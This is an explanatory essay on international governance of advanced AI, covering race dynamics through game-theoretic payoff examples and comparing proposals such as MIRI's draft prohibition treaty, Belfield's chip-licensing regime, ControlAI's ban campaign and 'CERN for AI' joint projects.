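# International institutions for advanced AI, and whether cultural change must come first

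## The coordination problem, and what institutions and norms can each do about it

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or beyond the current frontier, including systems that could match or exceed human experts across most fields. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Many people who build or study these systems think the work carries some risk of catastrophe, and that no company or country can lower the risk much by slowing down alone. That makes it a coordination problem, in which all the parties could do better by acting together but each has reasons not to. Proposed remedies include treaties, inspectorates and jointly run laboratories, but others argue that governments will neither create nor obey such institutions until attitudes change.

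### Why rivals might race

The coordination problem is usually called a race dynamic, in which each developer or state speeds up because it expects its rivals to do so, though all might prefer a slower pace. Company heads describe their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask why the agreement is hard. OpenAI complained of the same problem in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September,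 at what it called a "real competitive cost", and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards.

(It costs an executive nothing to say "I would stop if the others did", so these statements are weak evidence of what anyone would actually do.)

The best-known formal version of the coordination problem is a race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Each competitor can improve its chance of winning by reducing its own safety, which gives the others a reason to reduce theirs too.

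The pressure to keep developing AI may be stronger between states, because states care about relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes steadily less secure, no matter how much safer its own systems become.

Not everyone accepts that the players would all prefer restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against one such view, that some actor, usually the US government, should make reaching AGI before anyone else the main aim of its AI policy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the board.) Whether a race is a dilemma depends on how large the danger is. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who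 both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, against 1 each if both choose the safe one. But the danger builds up over the whole race. Two safe players can expect a total of 59 each, and two unsafe players 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so mutual restraint is better for both once the chance of ruin passes about 13 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent will therefore disagree about whether mutual restraint is worthwhile, and no institution will look equally useful to both.

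### Institutions, norms and binding constraints

An institution is a body or set of formal rules with a mandate, members and procedures, such as a treaty or an agency. In 2026, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI asked for an international organisation able to slow frontier AI development, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

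A norm is a shared expectation about what actors ought to do, upheld by approval, shame or conscience rather than formal penalties. Altman voiced a norm in September 2026 when he wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", a remark in the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But one executive's post does not make the expectation shared. Cultural change is slower and broader. It is a lasting shift in a group's norms, beliefs and habits.

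Three groups matter here, and their cultures can change separately. The public votes and can punish politicians for recklessness. AI developers, meaning executives, researchers and engineers, decide what to train and can refuse to train a system. Government elites (ministers, officials, military planners and their advisers) decide what counts as national security and whether to sign agreements. The public can be frightened of AI while officials still judge themselves by their lead over a rival. The claim that culture must change first is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose culture.

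The term "binding constraint" comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued against handing poor countries long lists of reforms. They reasoned that a government has limited political capital and should spend it on the constraint whose relaxation would have the largest direct effect on growth, which may not be the most glaring distortion. In their example, a country has very high taxes on foreign borrowing, but abolishing them does almost nothing if the economy is held back because nobody wants to invest. They also warned that distortions interact, so fixing one while leaving others in place can even do harm. For AI, a binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome even if the other obstacles remained. The world plainly lacks an AI inspectorate, but it doesn't follow that this is what keeps the race going.

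### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets −2. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0, even though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as one.

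Now make racing costly. An institution detects racing with probability p and imposes a penalty F, so a racer expects to lose pF. A norm adds an internal cost c, which a racer bears whether or not anyone catches it. Let x = pF + c. A's payoffs are then:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | −2 |
| **A races** | 4 − x | 0 − x |

If B holds back, racing pays for A only when 4 − x is more than 3, that is, when x is below 1. If B races, racing pays for A only when −x is more than −2, that is, when x is below 2. So:

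- Below x = 1, racing always pays.
- Between 1 and 2, A wants to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, in the sense that neither developer gains by switching alone.
- Above x = 2, restraint always pays.

In the middle range (a "stag hunt"), each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 3q − 2(1 − q) to A, and racing is worth 4q − x, so holding back is better when q is greater than 2 − x. A must be more than 90 per cent sure that B will hold back if x = 1.1, but only more than 10 per cent sure if x = 1.9. An institution too weak to compel anybody can therefore still do a lot of good by reducing how much trust restraint requires.

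More serious models have the same three-part structure. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. At low risk, only racing is stable; at intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are; at high risk, global racing is no longer stable, but pacing still is. The gap between the two risk cut-offs is (1 − g)β, where g is the speed of safety progress and β is the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit. The more rivals can hurt each other, the wider the range of risk in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of their numerical cases within that range, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does gets 0.3396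 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once, and this small loss is enough to keep the race going.

*Racing to Ruin* similarly divides outcomes by level of trust, in a model where each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

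### When institutions bind, and when norms do

Because p and F multiply, each is worthless without the other. The norm's cost c simply adds on. A few cases show what follows:

| Situation | p | F | c | x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is almost invisible | 0.02 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Racing always pays |
| The same, with double the penalty | 0.02 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Racing always pays |
| The same, with real inspection | 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.8 | Restraint always pays |
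| Good inspection, no agreed penalty | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Racing always pays |
| The same, with a strong norm | 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Expectations decide |

In the first three rows, the limiting factor is the institution. The parties have already accepted a penalty larger than anything they could gain by racing, but it hardly matters because they have no body that can inspect, so p is near zero. Whether anyone could build the means of inspection is a separate, technical question. In the last two rows, the limiting factor is the norm. Inspectors would catch nearly every racer, but the parties cannot agree on F, so those caught would face no penalty, and only c can push x past 1.

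Institutions and norms can also substitute for each other. A pure institution with p = 0.3 and F = 5 gives x = 1.5, and so does a pure norm with c = 1.5. There may therefore be more than one binding constraint. In the first row, a strong enough norm would also have changed the outcome, so two obstacles meet the definition at once, and the choice between them depends on which one people can actually change. The claim that institutions must come first, or that culture must, rests on a guess about which one that is.

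*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) gives a similar product for the institutional half. It sets an upper limit on the probability of defection of 1 / (1 + audit frequency × severity of sanctions × time to the next agreed milestone). If there are no audits or no sanctions, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. Young only sketches the proofs, so the formula is best read as a statement of the idea rather than a proven result.

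Fear of the catastrophe itself is not part of x. Unlike a penalty, which falls on the racer, a catastrophe falls on everyone. Suppose that both developers lose D if either one races. If B holds back, A gets 4 − D by racing and 3 by holding back, so a D above 1 deters A. If B races, A loses D either way, so racing still beats holding back by 2, however large D is. Shared danger can therefore move the developers into the middle range, but on these assumptions never past it. This helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who race however large the disaster, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a large enough perceived loss makes a moratorium each state's best choice. The outcome depends largely on whether one player's restraint lowers the danger by itself.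 In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it does for a while, because the leader sets the frontier.

### What the example leaves out

Real races have more than two players. Assume that a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone else, and that A is 90 per cent sure, independently, that each rival will hold back. With six rivals, A can be 53 per cent sure that all of them will hold back, and with seven, only 48 per cent. At x = 1.5, A needs to be 50 per cent sure, so it races once there is a seventh rival. Roussel and colleagues defend a two-player model by arguing that computing power and talent are extremely concentrated, which is fair for now. *Racing to Ruin* offers a more hopeful result, that the limit on how far firms push the technology holds for any number of them if they can see each other stop immediately.

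Players are also unequal. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call Subversion, in which the frontrunner is frightened enough to pause and the laggard uses the pause to try to overtake it. Norms can also differ between players. If A has a conscience worth 2.5, B has none, and there is no institution, then A always holds back and B always races, so A gets −2 and B gets 4. In this example, cultural change on just one side benefits the other.

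The game is played once, whereas real rivals watch and respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms hold back without inspections or moral motives, only because they expect cheating to set off a race. This requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. When firms can keep new models internal for a time, pacing at intermediate risk survives only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough.

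No authority stands above the great powers to impose F, so they must agree to a penalty that they might one day face themselves. In the symmetrical example they should agree gladly, since a pF above 2 raises each player's payoff from 0 to 3. A state that expects to win the race has much less reason to agree. Young proposes sanctions that take effect automatically within 72 hours of verified non-compliance. This would spare members an argument at the moment of punishment, but states would first have to join, and that decision is itself a coordination problem with its own expectations and norms.

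People who take the race dynamic seriously have drawn at least five conclusions from it. Some want a treaty enforced by an inspectorate. Others want states to build advanced AI in a joint international project. A third group thinks culture must change before any institution can work. A fourth blames rival interests and expects an opening only after a crisis. A fifth rejects a single world body.

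## The case for a treaty and an inspectorate

Company heads such as Hassabis and Amodei say they would rather slow down if their rivals did too. If they mean it, the obstacle is the lack of a body with agreed rules and the power to inspect. In the terms of the worked example, this means developers already want mutual restraint but race because p, the chance of catching a racer, is close to zero. Inspectors would raise p, so restraint would require less trust.

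Another argument for a treaty is that verification will get harder the longer governments wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, makes this case. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that parties do what they promised. It looks feasible now because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a handful of companies make. But each year of delay puts more chips into the world, gives states time to build secret data centres, and lets researchers find ways to do the same training with less hardware. If governments wait for attitudes to change first, inspection may no longer work by the time they act.

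Advocates also expect law to shape norms. Scher and colleagues point out that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, so a legal ban would make dangerous work unacceptable in the profession. The institution would then raise both p and c, the cost that conscience and disapproval impose. That's plausible, but their precedent for scientists holding back is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where researchers accepted voluntary limits without a treaty.

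### Where the idea comes from

In 2018 France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible new bodies, and Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for such bodies into seven models in *International AI Institutions*. The last column below gives the nearest of Ho's four, though the matches are rough.

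| Model | What such a body does | Nearest of Ho's four |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes agreed facts about the technology and its risks, as the IPCC does for climate | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum for compromise and informal standards, as the G7 does | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Brings national rules into line | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
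| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Checks compliance and responds to violations | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Prepares for crises and contains them | None |
| International joint research | Pools money and staff in a shared project | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Spreads the technology, or the gains from it | Frontier AI Collaborative |

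People who want an inspectorate usually have the enforcement model in mind. They often call it an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safeguards for nuclear facilities and inspects them. (The IAEA also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, so it covers more than one row of the table.)

An enforcement body may depend on softer institutions, because inspectors need some shared idea of what they are looking for and why it matters. Maas and Villalobos cite one critic who warns that almost two decades of scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, while there is much less agreement about some AI risks. They add that states now tend to extend old rules or adapt existing organisations, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

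### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) links four institutions that would license frontier AI rather than stop it.

The proposed system starts with domestic regulation. A government sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Belfield uses 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) and expects the figure to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. At first, companies would have to notify the government of a planned training run. As systems grow more capable, they would have to carry out a risk assessment and perhaps get prior approval. The rules would apply to roughly five to ten companies.

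An International AI Agency would harmonise these national regimes and monitor whether governments apply them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the AI summits and the network of government AI safety institutes, which in 2024 linked the EU with ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. In his sequence, the agency would at first only test frontier models, and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

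The agency's leverage would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their domestic regulation. Members would start by registering each chip under a unique ID, then track it from owner to owner with random audits, and eventually add monitoring features to the chip itself.

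The last institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models in heavily secured facilities. Belfield expects this training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, so smaller allies would gain a share in something they could not build alone.

Access to chips is the reward for compliance throughout. A company that refuses oversight may not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run, and a country that refuses certification cannot import them. This partly solves the problem that no authority stands above states to impose a penalty, because whoever controls the chip supply can impose the penalty F, the loss of chips, by refusing to sell.

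But the reward works best on countries that have to import chips. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and China has a growing supply chain of its own, so the reward is weakest for the two states that do most frontier development. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the final phase of his partnership. His proposal also builds partly on US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield acknowledges that the institutions could take years or decades to build, though he argues that each step would create pressure for the next, as members try to close loopholes and stop others from free-riding.

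### A treaty that prohibits superintelligence

Scher and colleagues start with an agreement between the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but bound nobody else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft therefore has the two countries lead a coalition open to everyone and form its first Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, does the daily work. The halt could last for decades because it rests on the belief, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever builds it.

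The core of the draft is a set of compute thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing, and developers may use only methods on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the technical body makes an exception, for instance for medicine or self-driving cars |
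| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their figures as best guesses.

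Monitoring would rely on tracking chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. An H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared jobs would show whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Engineers would need to assess how well these measures would work.

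The choice of 16 H100s is a compromise. At favourable settings, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster could run small experiments but could hardly complete a forbidden run.

The limits on research are the most unusual part. States would have to stop work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, allows developers to spread training over scattered sites, or improves AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Each state would create an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because they estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred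 really matter. They admit that a small group working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

If one state suspects another, it can demand an explanation. The other must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. The Executive Council can then order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. A state that takes such action must publish its purpose and stop once the threat is gone, and other parties agree not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

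A serious weakness is that a challenge inspection, the inspection of a suspected undeclared site, requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. For either country, p would depend on the permanent inspectors at its declared sites, on whistleblowers and on the other country's intelligence services, and F would depend on what the other country was willing to do. The draft more or less allows for this, since both countries receive everything the technical body learns and are expected to run their own verification. For the two leading powers, the treaty therefore works less as outside enforcement than as an agreement about how closely they may watch each other and how they may retaliate.

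To leave, a state must give 12 months' notice and first hand over or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues know that such clauses have failed before, since North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. Neither country seems likely to dismantle its data centres to comply with a treaty it has decided to leave.

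### ControlAI's case for a ban

ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, has argued for a halt since 2023. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments by AI companies inadequate for addressing an extinction risk. They proposed a global cap on training compute, safety evaluations that developers would have to pass, and a multinational consortium for advanced AI. A draft treaty from the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states that nobody should create human-level AI or superintelligence until the international community is confident that people can control it and the necessary governance is in place.

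ControlAI's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. The first is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or rogue development. In the third, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The 20 years allow time for the later phases, so the case for a ban doesn't require anyone to know today how to make superintelligence safe.

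ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* describes a ban that a sufficiently motivated and powerful group of countries would negotiate first, before bringing in the rest. ControlAI would try to motivate several countries in parallel. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and won the support of over 110 British lawmakers in little more than a year. That is a lot of attention for a small organisation, but support from individual lawmakers doesn't commit their government.

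Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the route is close to impossible. He sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and he says that advocates of prohibition should explain how it would happen. He makes an exception for a paper by ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI company, which he says would have middle powers threaten a former ally with sabotage of critical digital infrastructure. He credits it only with being honest about what a ban would take.

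Scher and colleagues also acknowledged in their 2025 draft that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept that admission in the version published in conference proceedings in July. They expect the will to appear once leaders understand the danger, so even the most detailed proposed treaty depends on government elites changing their minds before anyone signs it. That change is narrower than a cultural one, because a few dozen leaders could come to believe that superintelligence might kill them even if people in general kept thinking about technology and rivalry as they do now.

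### One training run under both designs

A company would need about two months to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

Under a mature version of Belfield's licensing regime, the company notifies its national regulator well in advance because the run is above the 10²⁶ threshold. It submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected abilities, security and testing plans. Independent assessors review the safety case, and training begins only if the regulator approves. Meanwhile, auditors receive anonymised reports on how large data centres are using their chips. They may also send cryptographic challenges to random chips, because a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. Evaluators test the finished model, and the regulator decides whether the company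 can release it. The International AI Agency checks that the regulator did its job. If the regulator did not, the country could lose its certificate and with it the right to import advanced chips.

The regulator has to decide when it knows least about the system. Belfield notes that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after release, so he uses computation as a warning sign. Licensing therefore depends on assessors being able to judge a training run in advance or stop it in time.

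Under MIRI's draft, the same company has already declared its data centre, and inspectors work there permanently. The company can use the chips to run existing models. It cannot lawfully start the new training run, which would pass the monitored threshold after about four minutes and the prohibition threshold after about seven hours. If it tries anyway, the inspectors should notice that the chips are working differently, and the company's own government must stop it. If the government protects the company instead, the matter becomes a dispute between states that can end in sanctions and perhaps sabotage.

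Under licensing, a regulator must judge whether a particular run is safe enough. Prohibition removes the need for that judgement but also stops many harmless runs. People who trust safety assessments will find MIRI's thresholds absurdly low, while those who don't will see licensing as officially approving a gamble.

### Agreeing first and settling the details later

The NPT set out the general duties first, and each country then settled the specifics of inspection separately with the IAEA. Scher and colleagues follow that pattern, leaving many definitions to annexes and letting the technical body choose and update the monitoring methods. The NPT is a precedent against a common objection to all such plans, that diplomats shouldn't negotiate until engineers have worked out how to verify a deal.

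They also make early agreement less risky by including a default that owners must switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing. Gaps in the technology then cost the owner money instead of creating a loophole in the treaty. This could be very expensive, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip monitoring robust enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would need physical access.

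Political agreement can get only so far ahead of verification. States signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty before they could verify every kind of nuclear test, but they left out underground tests because those were difficult to detect. An AI treaty on the same pattern might cover giant data centres but not research, and Scher and colleagues think such a treaty would fail. Their own staged path starts much more modestly, with joint declarations by the American and Chinese leaders on matters such as cyberattacks against power grids and hospitals.

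The same reasoning favours an inspectorate over a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that states fund and run together. Inspection can begin with a few rules and expand, and it doesn't require states to pool their best researchers, share their methods or agree on what to build. Scher and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence reliably pursue human goals, so a joint project might end the race and still produce the catastrophe. They would allow a globally monitored project once a strong record of safety research exists.

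The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, combines the approaches according to level of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build those that pose an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards exist. The scheme is simple in principle, but it requires someone to decide a system's risk level before the system exists.

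### The comparison with fissile material

Critics of an IAEA for AI say that uranium is a scarce physical substance, while AI is software that anyone can copy. Supporters usually answer that inspectors would count chips. Belfield argues that chips are the better target, because each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them.

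Inspection on this scale also has a precedent. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more. Scher and colleagues are unsure about those with 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Since their rule starts at 16, the smallest clusters would be found mainly through sales records, compulsory reporting and informants.

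This reply is sound but incomplete, because chips, unlike uranium, in effect become more powerful every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, which is more computation than went into GPT-4. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about 27 days to reach the ability that originally took it two years and 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft therefore restricts research, since a treaty that only counted chips would quickly lose its effect. Inspectors also cannot recall a trained model once its developer has released it for download.

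The nuclear comparison also sets too low a standard. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and the world has survived so far. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement could be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so their regime would have to do better than the one it copies. They acknowledge that precedents show states can adopt such measures but don't show that the measures would succeed. For people who fear harms short of extinction, a regime as imperfect as the nuclear one might still be well worth having.

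### Whether an agency could keep up

AI changes in months, while international organisations tend to act slowly. MIRI's draft includes emergency powers and short deadlines to address this. The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if delay would be dangerous. The changes last 30 days, after which the Executive Council must approve them. A state must admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours. Complaints must be answered within five days, half the maximum in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

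Even these deadlines leave time for a large data centre to do a lot of computation. With five days allowed for an explanation and one more for access, the 100,000 chips of the earlier example could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Permanent inspectors should catch a violation at a declared site well before then. A hidden cluster a tenth of the size is more worrying, because it could still perform twice the permitted maximum in six days, and the deadlines start to run only when somebody becomes suspicious.

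Still, most of the delay would probably come before the agency exists. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START, their 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals. MIRI's existing treaty text could shorten the drafting, but Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on who sits on the council, what happens to Taiwan's chip factories and how much foreign inspectors may see.

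## The case for a joint international project

Advocates of a joint project want the rivals to build advanced AI together, or at least study it together, so that they no longer have a reason to race. An inspectorate would monitor them but leave them as rivals. In the worked example, a developer that raced alone got 4 and the other got −2. If A and B jointly own the only laboratory, neither can get ahead of the other. Each also sees the other's work from the inside, so cheating is much easier to detect.

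In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, adds some practical reasons. He points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one project today, and it may not be the most advanced one. A single project with a long lead could also take its time over safety, because a small competitor couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety. He also argues that since superhuman AI would expose everyone to danger, everyone deserves a share of the benefits.

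Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a joint project is the lack of a detailed plan that suits companies and governments. But his own plan assumes that several of them already intend to take part, which he admits is a big assumption.

### Three projects with one name

People call at least three different projects a "CERN for AI".

| | Safety research centre | European developer | Single project |
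|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Studies and tests other developers' models | Builds its own general-purpose models | Builds the most capable systems in the world |
| Likely members | Any willing states | EU states and close partners | A coalition led by the United States, open to others later |
| Must other developers stop? | No | No | Sooner or later, at the frontier |

Only the single project could remove the reason to race, though the other two are easier to start.

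### A research centre for safety

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share physics equipment that no single country could afford. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes how an AI safety centre might copy it, with its own data centres and privileged access to companies' frontier models and training data. The centre would produce robustness tests and auditing tools for models, which companies have little reason to supply. CERN's council gives each member state one vote and usually decides by simple majority, so no member can dominate.

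But CERN's members own the accelerator that physicists need, whereas private companies own the frontier models, so a safety centre would depend on what the companies chose to share unless governments forced them to share more. It might struggle to recruit good researchers if it was always studying last year's systems, and moving safety researchers out of the companies could leave fewer people there to notice problems early. Chatham House also warns about cost and delay, since CERN's largest accelerator took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build, though chips are quicker to install.

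Such a centre would have little direct effect on the race. But it could help if rival governments trusted its estimate of the danger, because whether mutual restraint is worthwhile depends on how likely they think a disaster is.

### A European developer

The most detailed European plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The Centre wants Europe to build trustworthy general-purpose AI and eventually work on the world's most advanced systems.

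Research would follow two tracks. On the first, programme directors with a lot of freedom would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, much as the American defence research agency DARPA does. Each director would spend three months refining and defending a plan, then run the programme for five to seven years. On the second track, in-house teams would handle sensitive work, such as AI for cybersecurity, and work that needs one group to stay together, such as training large models. At least 25 per cent of computing and staff spending would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

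A board of national political representatives would set strategy, advised by two independent expert boards. The laboratory's managers would make daily decisions. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area countries plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote and see sensitive work, while partial members would get only the less sensitive research and products.

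The Centre recommends setting up the project as a joint undertaking, a type of EU body allowed under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Such a body can take public and private money, sell products, admit non-EU countries and pay competitive salaries. It is also quick to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, was running ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new intergovernmental organisation like CERN would take years. However, by the end of 2023 EuroHPC had only 36 staff and was finding it hard to recruit specialists.

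The Centre estimates the cost at €30 to 35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is a lot by European standards, as the EU capped computing investment in each of its existing "AI factories" at €400 million. But in January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said his company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, roughly three times the laboratory's three-year data-centre budget. The Centre replies that new training methods, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, give poorer competitors a chance. Even so, AI chips last about four years on average, so the laboratory would soon need more money.

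The problem with this plan as a way of ending the race is that a successful European laboratory would be another competitor, though perhaps a more careful one. The Centre wants Europe to become more competitive and says the world needs "multiple centers of innovation".

### Brundage's four stages

Brundage wants a growing coalition of companies and countries to merge their frontier work in four overlapping stages:

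1. **Security.** Members develop secure chips and data centres, so that nobody can remove a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a visible series of decisions involving many people.
2. **Safety.** Companies test each other's models, share safety research and agree on a plan for going further, including how much risk to accept.
3. **Scaling.** Members pool computing power, engineers and technical secrets to take AI well beyond human intelligence, with tests along the way.
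4. **Distribution.** The project uses its best systems on problems such as medicine and gives the world access to them, often in weaker versions.

Security comes first because otherwise thieves could steal whatever the members achieved together. Brundage calls the third stage the most dangerous, but suspects that even a fairly reckless version would be safer than letting companies scale up separately.

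He suggests starting with tiny commitments. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also sign an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough others have signed. In the worked example, A fears that it will hold back alone and get −2. The contract removes that risk when A signs, although B could still cheat later.

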